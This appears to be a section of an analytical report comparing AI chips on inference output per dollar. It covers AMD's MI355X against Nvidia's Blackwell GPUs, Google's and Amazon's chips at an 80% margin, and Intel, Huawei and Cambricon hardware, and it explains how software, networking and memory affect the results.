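The table compares the MI355X with Nvidia's chips on output per dollar of ownership cost. A value above 1 favors AMD. The peak column uses FP4 speeds because these tests ran in FP4. The GLM 5.3 results at 100 tokens per second are from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, as of mid-November 2026. The DeepSeek result is from an earlier edition, *Agentic Inference Costs*. The GLM 5/5.1 result is from SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*, and the GB300 comparison is from SemiAnalysis' page on the MI355X and GB300.

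| Model and test | Tokens per second per user | Nvidia chip | Expected from peak speed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3, coding agent | 100 | B200 | 1.3x | 1.0x |
| GLM 5.3, coding agent | 100 | B300 | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| GLM 5.3, coding agent | lowest of three speeds | GB300 | 1.0x | 0.9x |
| GLM 5.3, coding agent | highest of three speeds | GB300 | 1.0x | 1.2x |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agent | 50 | B200 | 1.3x | 0.4x |
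| GLM 5/5.1, 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 36 | GB200 | 1.2x | 0.14x |

AMD's chip does about as well as its peak speed suggests on GLM 5.3, but far worse in the last two rows. The final row probably exaggerates the gap, because SemiAnalysis warns that when separate groups of GPUs process the prompt and generate the answer, it divides the cost by only one group of chips.

Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026), a test done in partnership with AMD, was more favorable to AMD and found up to 2.15 times as many tokens per dollar on the MI355X. Most of that advantage comes from the price. The report used average rental prices of $4.71 an hour for the MI355X and $7.80 for the B200, a ratio of 1.66, while the MI355X was 1.30 times as fast on the model with the 2.15x result. With SemiAnalysis's ownership costs of $1.50 and $1.73 an hour, the 2.15x shrinks to 1.5x. On the model where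 the B200 was faster, AMD's advantage in tokens per dollar shrinks from 1.42x to nothing.

All these tests measure inference. They say little about large training runs, which depend more on the links between servers.

### Why the same peak speed gives different output

Software explains the largest gaps between Nvidia's and AMD's chips. In *AgentX*, Nvidia's chips were more than 20 times as fast as AMD's MI355X on the model Qwen3.5 at 90 tokens per second per user, when both ran the same open-source program. The hardware differences are far smaller. On GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens per second, Nvidia's cost per token was as little as a fifth of AMD's. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* calculates that AMD's would have been higher even if its chips were free, because the operator would still pay for power and hosting.

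Software updates can also change how the chips compare within weeks. Until August 21, 2026, the MI355X roughly matched the B200 per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Then engineers at Nvidia and the startup Inferact improved vLLM, a program for running models, and the B200 pulled ahead. Between October 2 and mid-November, the B200's cost per token on GLM 5.3 fell 53%. AMD has made similar gains. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) measured an improvement of up to 2x on the MI355X between December 2025 and January 2026.

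According to Patel and colleagues, AMD's main weakness was combining three techniques that large operators use together: FP4 arithmetic, separate GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers, and spreading a model's parts across many GPUs. The MI355X was competitive in FP8 and with some of these techniques alone, but fell well behind when all three ran at once. AMD responded in March with *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026), which says the MI355X often matches or beats Nvidia's GB300 rack when both run in the same mode. That is consistent with the benchmark, but a same-mode comparison leaves out the performance gap for a buyer who can use the faster mode on only one of the chips.

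Comparing two Nvidia products shows the separate effect of networking. A GB200 is only about 10% faster than a B200 at peak, but it can exchange data quickly with 71 other GPUs instead of seven. Patel and colleagues found that each GB200 produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 at 60 tokens per second per user. At 130 tokens per second per user, the advantage was close to zero, because each chip served so few users that the work fitted on eight GPUs. AMD's MI355X also comes in groups of eight, and Helios is the company's first system to link 72.

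AMD's larger memory is sometimes an advantage. The open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 TB in a 4-bit format. That is nearly all the usable memory in a server with eight B200s, leaving too little room for users' sessions. Eight MI355Xs have 2.3 TB. At some response times, the MI355X running AMD's own software delivered more performance per dollar on this model than even the GB300 rack.

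Memory also matters for smaller models, because a chip that can store a session's earlier results doesn't have to recompute them. Quilici and colleagues found that B300s serving 384 sessions retrieved 91% of these stored results from their fast memory. B200s, which have less memory, retrieved only 73% while serving about half as many sessions.

These effects also make peak speed an unreliable guide to progress over time. Nvidia reports that a GB300 rack's cost per token in the coding test is as little as a tenth that of a server with eight H200s. Based on SemiAnalysis's ownership costs, peak FP8 speed per dollar improved only 1.3x, and comparing FP4 on the GB300 with FP8 on the H200 raises the gain to 4x. The tenfold reduction is Nvidia's most favorable case, but it suggests that some buyers gained more from Blackwell than FLOP/s per dollar shows.

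Buyers who pay Nvidia's price premium over AMD are therefore paying partly for software and networking. On models where AMD's software works well, the MI355X costs about the same per token as Nvidia's GPUs or slightly less. On other models, Nvidia's GPUs cost less per token despite their higher price.

### Google's and Amazon's chips at Nvidia's margin

Epoch AI scores Google's TPU v6e at 5.9 and Amazon's Trainium2 at 4.4 relative to the H100, far above any AMD chip. But those scores are based on the two chips' procurement cost, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's margin.

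To remove that difference, the table applies the same gross margin to every chip. The margin is 80%, roughly Nvidia's on a GB300, so each price is five times the production cost. For the TPUs, production cost is the middle of the range that Epoch AI estimates for Broadcom. For Trainium2, it is the $4,000 that SemiAnalysis estimates Amazon pays, which slightly overstates the cost because it includes the design partners' profit.

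| Chip | Price to Google or Amazon | Score at that price (H100 = 1) | Production cost | Price at an 80% margin | Score at an 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 5.9 | $1,750 | $8,750 | 2.8 |
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 5.1 | $5,050 | $25,250 | 2.4 |
| Trainium2 | $4,000 | 4.4 | $4,000 | $20,000 | 0.9 |
| GB300 | not applicable | not applicable | $8,600 | $43,000 | 2.3 |

If Google and Amazon priced their chips at an Nvidia-like margin, the TPU v7 would offer almost the same FLOP per dollar as the GB300, and Trainium2 would offer slightly less than the H100. The TPU v6e would still be about 20% ahead of the GB300, probably because it has only 32 GB of memory, and memory is the most expensive part of most AI chips. Google and Amazon get more computing per dollar mainly because they don't pay Nvidia's margin. Their chips don't seem to be much cheaper to make for the same peak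 speed.

That still saves Google and Amazon money, though they also pay for chip design, which production cost leaves out. Their cloud customers benefit only if the two companies pass on the saving.

Epoch AI's data don't yet include Google's new TPU sales to outside customers or a price for them. If a GB300 costs the estimated $43,000, a TPU v7 would offer more TPP per dollar at any price below about $26,000. For 8-bit speed per dollar, the threshold would be about $40,000.

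### Intel, Huawei and Cambricon

Intel's Gaudi 3 sold poorly despite its good peak performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI, Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of the chips in 2025 for about $3 billion, or $12,000 to $15,000 each. On paper each chip roughly matches an H100, so buyers would have paid about half as much for the same speed. Intel missed a $500 million sales target in 2024, and in mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory.

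Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, reaches 780 to 800 TFLOPS in FP16, about 80% of the H100's speed. It is a poor check on Nvidia's prices because US export rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Huawei doesn't have to compete with them there. Weaker competition from Nvidia also seems to have raised prices at Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer. Epoch AI estimates from Cambricon's annual reports that the average price of its Siyuan 590 rose from about $6,400 in 2024 to $8,500 in 2025, as the US restricted Nvidia's H20 and more Chinese companies began buying from Cambricon. Although the chip hadn't changed, it went from offering 14% more speed per dollar than an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic to about 20% less.
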